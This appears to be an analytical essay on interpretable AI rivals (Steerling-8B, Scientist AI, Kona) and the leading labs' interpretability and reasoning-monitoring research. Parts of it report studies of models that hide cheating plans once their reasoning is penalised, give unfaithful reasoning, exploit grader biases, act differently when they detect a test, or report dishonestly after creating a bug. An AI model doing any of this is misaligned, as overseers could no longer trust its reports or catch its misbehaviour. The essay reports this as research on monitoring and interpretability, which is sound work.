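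| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |

The company says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average, which is fair, since their mean is 57.8. The most informative comparison is with LLaDA, another diffusion model, which used about twice the compute and scored ten points higher. The gap is wider for the versions that follow instructions, which are closer to what a customer would use. On six tests, Steerling-8B averages 33.6, while five opaque models average 45.4, with scores from 27.9 to 55.4. Most of the opaque models' scores come from their developers' reports, so testing conditions may differ.

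Some of the shortfall is unrelated to interpretability. Madsen and colleagues admit to training on too little mathematics and code, and to hiding too much of the text from the model late in training. The second mistake lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge by about a quarter from its peak, though a later stage of training reversed much of that drop. The table therefore can't show how much interpretability reduced performance, but it does show that a small company can train a usable model of this kind on 320 chips in about three weeks. The opaque models in the table are all far less capable than the leading labs' current products.

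### Is the cost of interpretability really fixed?

Guide Labs says that interpretability imposes "a fixed offset, not a growing tax." A "fixed offset" can mean at least two things, and in one of them the burden still grows. If the claim is true in a sense that rules out such growth, a leading lab could adopt the design without falling behind.

Researchers often find that a model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, falls with training compute roughly like this:

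loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, and A and α describe how quickly the loss falls as compute increases. E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss.

Suppose that an interpretable model's loss is always higher by the same amount, δ. To match an opaque model trained with compute C, it needs a larger amount C′ such that

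A × C′^(−α) + δ = A × C^(−α)

and solving for the multiple of compute gives

C′ ÷ C = (1 − δ × C^α ÷ A)^(−1/α)

As C grows, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the multiple grows without limit. Once the opaque model's reducible loss has fallen to δ, no amount of compute will let an interpretable model match it. If instead the interpretable model's *reducible* loss is always r times the opaque model's, the multiple is r^(1/α) at every scale.

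The difference is easy to miss in small models. This table uses hypothetical values, with α at 0.2 and the reducible loss starting at 1.

| Opaque model's compute | Its reducible loss | Multiple needed if loss is always 0.05 higher | Multiple needed if reducible loss is always 5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| 3,125 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 32 | 1.28 |

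A company that tested only the first row couldn't tell whether interpretability would always require about a quarter more compute or eventually require 32 times as much.

Guide Labs has described its results inconsistently. In 2025, Ismail and colleagues reported that the lines for opaque and interpretable models were parallel on a chart with logarithmic scales, which implies a constant ratio of *total* loss. The 2026 web summary says the lines have "the same slope and a small constant gap." A constant ratio would also leave the interpretable model permanently behind, because total loss includes the irreducible term E. If E is 1.86 and the ratio is 1.02, the interpretable model stays at least 0.037 behind however much compute is used.

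The technical report doesn't show the same slope. It fits the best loss at each compute budget to a power of compute, and the powers differ:

| Type of model | Opaque | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The interpretable models improve faster. Taken literally, these lines cross and the interpretable models end up ahead, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim this. They attribute the steeper line to a handicap in the small models that shrinks as the models grow. Guide Labs used the same concept library at every size, so the module makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the slopes are weak evidence of how much performance a large model loses by being interpretable. A second fit, which includes E, gives a lower E for the interpretable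 models, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The comparison also covers a narrow range of compute. The opaque models used from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and the interpretable ones from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap across a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², or 760 times the top of that overlap, and has no opaque counterpart. The company forecast its loss fairly well from smaller models, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72. But those models were also interpretable, so the forecast tests whether the design scales predictably, not how much interpretability raises the loss. The forecast's error of 0.11 is also more than twice the gap in the hypothetical table, so it could easily mask a gap of that size.

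The technical report therefore establishes neither a constant gap nor a constant ratio. The module's shrinking share of the weights is a decent reason to expect the overhead to stay modest, but the evidence doesn't show that it is "fixed". The comparison also leaves out possible overhead from labelling the training text and from using diffusion. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because it suits interpretability, but comparing one diffusion model with another can't show any overhead that diffusion adds. Training an opaque counterpart to Steerling-8B on the same data would be much more informative than another extrapolation. The main run took about 161,000 chip-hours, which any leading lab could spare.

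### Scientist AI

The developers of Scientist AI want a system that answers questions without having goals of its own. If asked how likely a chemical plant is to leak when an operator opens a certain valve, it would return a probability and leave the decision to others. The developers also want an argument that training is unlikely to produce any other kind of system. People would not necessarily be able to read Scientist AI's neural network.

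*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out the original proposal, a Bayesian system that would consider every theory that fits the data, give simpler theories more weight, and average their predictions by weight. Suppose one theory of the plant has a weight of 80% and implies no leak, and another has a weight of 20% and implies a 50% chance of one. A system that used only the first theory would report no danger, but the weighted average is a 10% chance of a leak, which is enough to make an operator stop.

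In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry that ordinary language models may pick up something like human goals by imitating text written by people who had them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the models for the effects their answers have on the people or tests that score them. Either imitation or reinforcement learning could produce a system that steers events in ways nobody asked for.

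The design is meant to prevent the first problem by labelling where statements come from. If a forum user writes that a vaccine is dangerous, the training data records that this person made this claim on this date. The training data includes a statement as fact only if it is a direct measurement, the result of a computation, or proven. Hypotheses take the same form as facts, but the system has to estimate whether they are true. The predictor can then treat a person's threats, boasts and wishes as evidence about that person instead of copying them.

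To prevent the second problem, training must never depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. For example, if a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. Rewarding the system when its published predictions come true could therefore teach it to cause bank runs. Scientist AI learns only from a fixed set of data, so it isn't rewarded for causing what it predicts.

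A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with staying silent. The system withholds the answer if the increase exceeds its limit. For example, if the chance of harm is 0.1% with silence and 1% with the answer, the odds rise about tenfold.

The central theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, training is still unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues assume, and argue, that predictors with this pattern of errors are rare among all possible predictors and that nothing in training favors them.

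How much this helps depends on whether the errors share a cause. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger at ten separate steps, with a 10% chance at each. If the errors are independent, the chance of all ten is one in ten billion. If one flaw causes them all, such as a tendency to underestimate any danger that involves computers, the chance could be as high as 10%. Neural networks do learn such broad tendencies, so the result depends mostly on the assumption that dangerous patterns are rare. Bengio and colleagues give arguments for this assumption, but the theorem does not prove it.

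They acknowledge the guarantee's limits. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse accurate predictions. It also measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so a predictor could meet the standard and still miss a hazard that the data gives no sign of. And somebody could build the predictor into a system that does pursue goals.

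Scientist AI remains mostly a specification. The whole argument depends on a step that labels every statement by its source, but Bengio and colleagues list requirements for that step without supplying a finished algorithm. LawZero does not appear to have released a Scientist AI model that outsiders could test. Even if Scientist AI succeeds, it may not replace the leading labs' models. One proposed use is as a guardrail for other AI systems, which a lab could buy to keep selling its existing models.

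### Kona and the Sudoku test

Logical Intelligence calls Kona the first commercial energy-based reasoning model. Such a model proposes a complete solution and assigns it a number, called the energy, which is low when the solution satisfies all the constraints and high when it breaks some. The model then adjusts the solution to lower the energy.

A toy problem shows the method. Suppose that two numbers, x and y, must add up to 10, and that x must be 2 more than y. One possible energy is

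energy = (x + y − 10)² + (x − y − 2)²

At the starting point, x = 5 and y = 5, the first constraint holds but the second doesn't, and the energy is 4. Calculus shows that the energy falls fastest when x rises and y falls by the same amount. Changing each by 1 gives x = 6 and y = 4, where the energy is 0. A language model that had written "x = 5" would have to detect the problem later and start again.

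Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports a public contest on hard Sudoku puzzles between the company's model, Kona, and a group of language models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kona solved 96.2% of the puzzles, in about a third of a second each. The language models solved 2% overall, and the best of them solved 6.9%. Computing cost about $4 for Kona to solve nearly 13,000 puzzles and around $11,000 for the language models' attempts.

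These results suggest that an energy-based model can be much faster and cheaper at this kind of problem. But Logical Intelligence had switched off the language models' ability to run code. It explains that the models could otherwise have written a short program that tries every possibility, which would have tested their coding rather than their reasoning. That restriction makes sense for an experiment on reasoning, but a customer with a scheduling problem has no reason to adopt it. The short program would also beat Kona, since it solves every valid puzzle.

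The contest also compared a system that had learned Sudoku with general-purpose systems. (The company says that Kona learned the rules without seeing solved puzzles, though it describes a separate experiment that used half-hidden solutions.) The company ran the test itself in early 2026, on models that the labs have since replaced. It claims that more computing can't fix the problem because the limit is inherent in writing one token at a time. That seems too strong, both because a language model can write out a whole grid, check it, and write a better one, and because confident predictions about the limits of an old technology have often been wrong. The model may revise its grids badly and expensively, but that is a matter of degree rather than an inherent limit.

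The contest also doesn't show that Kona is interpretable or verifiable. It isn't obvious that people can read the internal numbers Kona adjusts. Because Kona learned the constraints, a low energy is only its own estimate that a solution is right, and it still failed on nearly 4% of the puzzles. Anyone can verify a finished Sudoku by checking its rows, columns and boxes, but that verifies only the output and works equally well on a grid from Claude. Logical Intelligence wants to sell to chip designers and power grid operators, for whom writing down every constraint correctly may be the hardest part. Sudoku doesn't test this, because its rules can be stated in one sentence.

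### Money and customers

Guide Labs raised a seed round of $9 million, according to Morishige. Anthropic raised $107 billion in November, about 12,000 times as much. LawZero began in 2025 with roughly $30 million in donations. Some investors are willing to fund new architectures, since two start-ups whose main promise is not interpretability have reportedly raised about $1 billion each. AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, builds systems that learn to predict how their surroundings change. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, wants to build systems that learn from their own trial and error.

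Famous founders explain some of that difference, but the pattern still suggests that investors will pay much more for a chance at greater capability than for interpretability. This matters because, in the economic models above, a better technology can lose if its owner can't afford the research to develop it.

Guide Labs is the only one of the three selling something close to a leading lab's product. In June 2026 it introduced Clarity, a service built on Steerling-8B, but there seem to be no public sales figures. The base model Morishige tried could handle only 4,096 tokens (around 3,000 words) at a time, which is too little for a long contract or a full loan file. It produced between 1.5 and 3 tokens a second, partly because the software didn't properly support the machine. Morishige liked the steering but concluded that the model wasn't ready to replace the models businesses use.

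A bank might still choose Steerling-8B for a narrow job, such as sorting short complaints, if it had to show which topics influenced each decision. The labs would lose little revenue, because the bank would otherwise need only a small, cheap opaque model. Kona is aimed at engineering problems for which language models were never the obvious tool, and Scientist AI has no product on sale. There is no public sign that the labs are losing sales to any of the three.

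## Is the labs' work on explaining their existing models a response to these rivals?

This work is probably not a response to these rivals. The leading labs were studying the insides of neural networks years before anyone released an interpretable language model to rival theirs, and they cite safety and competition with each other as their reasons. The work may still slow the rivals down, because a customer who gets a partial explanation from a familiar supplier has less reason to look elsewhere. The effect should depend partly on how good the explanations are, and the labs are fairly frank about that in their papers.

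### How Anthropic traces a single answer

After attention, each transformer layer processes every token separately with small units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so knowing which ones are active explains very little. This apparently happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get around this by training a substitute for the neurons. The substitute takes the hidden state at each layer as input and approximates the neurons' output, using a much larger set of units called features. Training penalises it for errors and for switching on many features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, and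 many features match a recognisable concept.

To explain one answer, the researchers run the prompt through the original model. They copy its attention to each earlier token, which the features don't cover, and hold it fixed. They also measure the difference between the substitute and the original, and add it back as unexplained "error nodes". Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the computation, and an earlier feature contributes its activity multiplied by a weight. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows in a graph and discard the unimportant parts, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

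Adding the errors back guarantees that the full graph reproduces the model's answer, much as the residual does in Steerling-8B. So a matching answer isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. One is a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In the other, longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin".

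The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that weren't capitals. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and noted which features stood for California. On the Dallas prompt, they turned the Texas features off and the California features on, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

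Changing the supposed cause changed the answer as the explanation predicted. This is much better evidence than the image explanations that still looked plausible after researchers had scrambled the network.

### How much a trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a substitute without error corrections, on a small research model with 18 layers. Its top choice for the next token matched the original's about half the time. (They used only prompts that the original got right without being very confident, so the match on easier text is probably higher.)

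They checked faithfulness in two ways. In one test, they suppressed individual features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects in exactly the right order. In a broader test, they made identical changes to the original model and the corrected substitute. The effects were broadly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over the following layers.

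Long explanations deserve less trust than short ones. If each step in an explanation had an independent 90% chance of being right, a two-step explanation would be right 81% of the time and an eight-step explanation only 43%.

Holding attention fixed causes a different problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active just after the "(B)" in the question, but it didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because the model did that through attention. A trace of the refused loan could similarly show that the applicant's debts contributed to the refusal, but not why the model drew on them rather than the savings listed on the next line.

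The method also did badly on a disguised request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused the request, but almost everything in the graph at that point was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. An auditor would most want an explanation for strange inputs like this.

### The words a model is ready to say

Anthropic published a cheaper method in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer they calculate

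J = average of (change in the final hidden state ÷ change in this layer's hidden state)

over a thousand prompts. As a simplified example, suppose that raising one number in the hidden state by 0.1 raises the later score for "spider" by 0.2 in one text and by 0.4 in another. The slopes are 2 and 4, and their average is 3. Averaging filters out effects that are peculiar to one text. Multiplying a hidden state by J and passing the result through the model's usual output layer gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such slopes.

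One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the hidden state that corresponds to "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, this kind of swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

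The parts that the lens can put into words account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden state, but they have a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts such as "China" without using the lens, then split each one into a part the lens could express and a much larger remainder. Swapping the expressible part changed the answer as expected on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they also stopped the swap from altering the expressible part.

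But a word that appears in the lens may have no effect on the task. When Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Sonnet said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. If "debt" appeared in the lens while a model read a loan file, the bank would still have to replace the word and check whether the decision changed.

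Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching these words would be enough to catch a misbehaving model. A harmful habit could become so automatic that it bypasses the words, and a plan with no one-word name might not show up clearly. The researchers also can't make sense of some of the lists.

Outsiders have begun to examine the method. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their queries. But their commentary is about the comparison with human consciousness, not how often the lens misses something, which a bank would want to know.

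### Google DeepMind's second thoughts

Google DeepMind had put considerable effort into sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of the substitute used in circuit tracing. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The test included tricks for disguising a request absent from the training data. The team had hoped that a detector built from a few readable features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

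They compared it with a linear probe, a much simpler detector that flags a prompt when a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state is high. It learns the weights from labelled examples. The probe did better, and it needs little compute. Smith and colleagues cited this result and parallel work as their reason for making fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for now.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They found several tasks that sparse autoencoders seemed to do well, but then got similar results with simpler methods. (The two studies aren't fully independent, since DeepMind's Neel Nanda worked on both.) In an informal account, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit that promising results "initially tricked" them, and that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared when they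 looked hard for a good alternative.

More recent work suggests that the features themselves may often be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial data with known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

A dictionary can reproduce a hidden state perfectly without using any of the true features. For example, if the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a dictionary that instead contains (1, 1) and (1, −1) can describe the hidden state (3, 1) as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1).

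Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, accept that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This distinction seems fair, because a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to find. A bank could train a probe to check whether its model had picked up applicants' ethnicity, but if it had no idea what the model had picked up, it would need something more like the dictionary of concepts that a sparse autoencoder learns.

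### Reading the model's written reasoning

OpenAI has put much of its effort into a simpler method, which is to read the working that its reasoning models write out before they answer. A person or another model can check this working for signs of trouble. The method covers every answer for which the model writes out its reasoning, costs little, and produces ordinary language instead of a graph.

Writing out its working often helps a model, because it has a fixed number of layers for each token and can use an intermediate result later if it writes it down. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this. When they suppressed the words shown by the Jacobian lens, Sonnet's performance on a set of mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer directly.

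Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of an answer or even describe a different method. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the times it used one.

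Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it does. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave out the plan and went on cheating. The researchers advised developers not to train directly on the reasoning, so that they could still use it to detect misbehaviour.

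### Anthropic's target for 2027

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He worried that training could produce models that deceive people or seek power, and that researchers had no way of catching them doing so. According to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027.

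Anthropic doesn't appear to have claimed success yet. The July 2026 paper's lens takes fewer resources and is easier to use than circuit tracing, but the paper does not present it as sufficient for monitoring, which suggests that the goal is still some way off.

It may also be hard to tell when Anthropic's methods detect most problems, because researchers would need to know how many problems exist, including the ones they missed. One way around this is to plant faults in a model. Gurnee and colleagues examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave, one to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it and one to write malicious code. The lens showed words such as "bias" in the first and "secretly" in the second.

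That is encouraging, but a method that caught only half of such faults would still catch both of these a quarter of the time. The researchers also knew which faults they had planted, while an auditor of a new model would not know what faults it had.

### Were the rivals the reason?

Evidence that the labs were responding to interpretable rivals could come from the timing of their work on explaining existing models, the reasons they gave for it, a shift in spending, or the lack of a better explanation. The timing mostly counts against this explanation.

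| Date | Leading labs | Interpretable rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish a series on circuits in image networks | |
| 2021 | Some of them help to found Anthropic, which begins publishing on circuits in transformers | |
| 2023 | Anthropic extracts readable features from a small language model | |
| 2025 | Anthropic publishes circuit tracing in March; DeepMind reassesses sparse autoencoders | LawZero begins; Guide Labs describes an interpretable model with 8 billion weights |
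| Early 2026 | | Guide Labs releases Steerling-8B; Logical Intelligence publishes Kona's Sudoku results |
| July 2026 | Anthropic publishes the Jacobian lens | |

Only the Jacobian lens came after Steerling-8B, and it builds on older methods for reading words out of hidden states. Dehaene and Naccache were already discussing a draft with Anthropic at the end of May. Steerling-8B could have sped up the work in the three months before that, but there is no sign that it did.

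The idea of interpretable design is older than these companies. Rudin was arguing for it in 2018. Dating the threat from then would allow everything Anthropic has done to count as a response, just as dating the threat from steam early enough makes almost any later progress in sail fit the theory.

No leading lab seems to have publicly cited an interpretable rival as a reason for explaining its existing models. Lindsey and colleagues say they want to understand models better and "assess their fitness for purpose". Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens with many other ways of studying a finished model. They mention proposals to build something like a workspace into a network's architecture, but only in a discussion of consciousness. The lack of such statements is weak evidence that rivals didn't motivate the work, since a large company has little to gain by advertising a small competitor.

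Amodei did, however, give a commercial reason in his essay, writing that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage, especially in industries where customers value an explanation for each decision. He urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to invest more in interpretability, and said the same to any competitor who didn't want Anthropic to have that advantage. This is the closest thing to a publicly stated competitive motive, but the competitors he had in mind were other developers of opaque models.

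The labs don't appear to publish what they spend on interpretability, so outsiders can't tell whether its share of their research has grown. The clearest shift on record is DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, which its team attributed to test results. Sparse autoencoders are the technique that most resembles Steerling-8B's library of concepts, but DeepMind made this decision before Steerling-8B came out, so it doesn't show how DeepMind would react to a successful rival now.

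### What else could explain the work

Safety is the motive that best fits the labs' choice of experiments. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens when a model was being tested, and that suppressing them could bring out malicious behaviour it had not otherwise shown. The finding would be of little use to a loan officer, but it matters a great deal to someone who fears that models behave well only when they detect a test.

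The research also helps Anthropic improve its products, which the company would want to do even if Guide Labs did not exist. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They then tested it without interruptions on cases in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug, created one itself, and now had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the words that the training had added to the lens, the score rose to 0.22.

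Customers and reputation probably matter too. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* presents the research to business readers as part of what sets Anthropic apart from other labs. But Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing how popular open models produce their answers, which both outside researchers and competitors can use. This suggests that Anthropic isn't trying to keep the advantage to itself, though it may want its method to become the standard.

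Regulation explains less of the labs' work. American lenders must give specific reasons each time they refuse credit, but the labs' best-known demonstrations involve subjects such as state capitals, poems and spiders. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs of a model's computation take considerable time and effort to understand, so a bank could not use them to explain every refusal.

Safety therefore seems to be the main reason Anthropic began trying to explain its models, and commercial advantage over the other labs is probably one reason it continues. The work could be a response to Guide Labs, LawZero or Logical Intelligence, but the public record can be explained without assuming so.

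The Jacobian lens needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer, so a lab could run it on every answer. If lenders began to buy Steerling-8B, and a lab soon afterwards offered lenders an explanation with each decision but gave its other customers nothing similar, it would become much more likely that the lab was responding to a rival.

### Does the research make opaque models look acceptable?

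Critics care less about why the labs do this work than about its effects. Rudin objected that explaining black boxes after the fact perpetuates bad practice, and the objection applies to language models too. A bank could show its regulator a neat graph of how its model made one loan decision. The regulator might conclude that the bank understands its model, even though the method worked in only a quarter of cases and the graph came from one of them. The bank would then have less reason to try a readable model.

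The researchers can point to several differences between their work and the explanations that Rudin criticized. They test explanations by changing the model, and they publish their failures. DeepMind's team announced that a technique it had invested in did worse than a simpler one, which it would have had little reason to do if its aim were to make opaque models look good. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in particular cases, and warn that the selection is biased.

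Amodei gives a broader reply in his essay, where he writes of AI progress that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." If companies are going to use opaque models anyway, understanding a quarter of the cases is better than understanding none. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but Anthropic is one of the companies advancing AI, and choosing a more interpretable architecture would also be a way to steer it.

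The researchers are open about their work's limitations, which answers the charge that they are misleading people. Their work could still affect the market, because a buyer may see the graph and never read the section on limitations. Nobody appears to have tested this by studying how banks or regulators choose between models after seeing such explanations.

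## What have the labs built, borrowed or bought from the alternatives?

The leading labs have built a few interpretable models, but as research tools rather than products. They have borrowed more from symbolic AI, whose tools now run the code and check the proofs that language models write. They have bought very little, and as of December 2026 none appears to have acquired a company that makes interpretable or verifiable models.

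### A transformer made mostly of zeros

OpenAI has produced the most developed example of a lab's own interpretable design. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes it hard to say what any one neuron does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, which eliminates most of those connections.

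After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each part of the model and sets the rest to zero. A weight can come back if a later step makes it large enough. The model starts with all its weights, and the number kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains. With so few connections, the model is less able to spread a concept across many neurons.

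Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code, then wrote 20 small tests, each with a choice between two possible next tokens. For each test, they looked for the smallest set of model parts that could pass it, which they call a circuit. To find a circuit, they attached an on/off switch to every part of the model and ran an algorithm that adjusted the switches to reduce both the errors and the number of parts left on. Switching a part off fixes its activity at its average value, so it no longer responds to the text. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

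At any given loss on the tests, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or "dense", model that predicted code about equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, switching off only the circuit. The model then did badly, which suggests that it needed the circuit.

### One circuit from start to finish

In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that handles this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely.

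Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects a mark of either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later, in a single attention step, the last token uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it. The copied signal favours a closing mark of the same kind.

Some invented numbers show how the attention step picks out one token. Suppose nine other tokens follow the opening mark. The step gives each token a score and weights it in proportion to *e* raised to that score. If the opening mark scores 8 and the others score 0, the mark's share is

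e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + 9) = 99.7%

so almost nothing else affects the result. If the second neuron's signal is +1 at the opening mark, about +1 arrives at the end of the text, and the model closes with a double mark.

This explanation covers the whole path from the text to the answer, while Steerling-8B's exact explanations cover only its last step. But the task is about as simple as a language task can be. Gao and colleagues traced only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

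Another of the three circuits, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, provides better evidence that the explanations are right. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the cutoff is 0.1. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model writes two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly write one if the explanation is right.

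The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, then confirmed it by testing the complete model on longer lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A made-up explanation would be unlikely to predict an error that nobody had noticed.

### Why OpenAI can't sell it

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Because a sparse model's many zeros are scattered, a chip must either process them anyway or use slower circuits that can skip them. Gao and colleagues report that the fast circuits on Nvidia's H100 perform about 989 trillion operations a second and the other circuits about 60 trillion. They think better software would narrow the gap, but that models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

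Steerling-8B's main training run took about three weeks. On the same chips, training a sparse model that needed 100 times as much computing would take nearly six years, and one that needed 1,000 times as much would take 57 years.

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, so a lab can recover some of the lost capability. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading models have many billions. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both the size limit and the amount of computing required as unsolved problems.

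### Replacing dense models or studying them?

Gao and colleagues mainly want to study dense models. They write that training interpretable frontier models from scratch with this method will be "infeasible". They propose building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the hope that the same kinds of circuit appear in larger dense ones.

They also tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with "bridges" between them at each stage of the computation. Each bridge translates the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and back. The training aimed to let a computation start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other while still giving the dense model's answer.

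In one experiment, the dense model read text that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers found the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of mark, changed its value to the one for a single mark, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark, so the bridge had carried information that the dense model used. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used small models with four layers, so they provide little evidence about whether a bridge to a leading model would work.

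OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents the work as a complement to post-hoc analysis. It also leaves open the possibility of finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models, which "might be easier to put in production". But in a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the paper's lead author, Leo Gao, calls having to train a special model "a downside of our approach, that we put up with" to get clean circuits.

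The project is an odd response to an interpretable rival. OpenAI built a model that people can read more thoroughly than Steerling-8B, but its researchers mainly hope it will help them understand the models people can't read. The project also doesn't look borrowed from the challengers. The paper cites Anthropic's earlier work on interpretable design but not Rudin or Guide Labs, and it came out about three months before Guide Labs released Steerling-8B.

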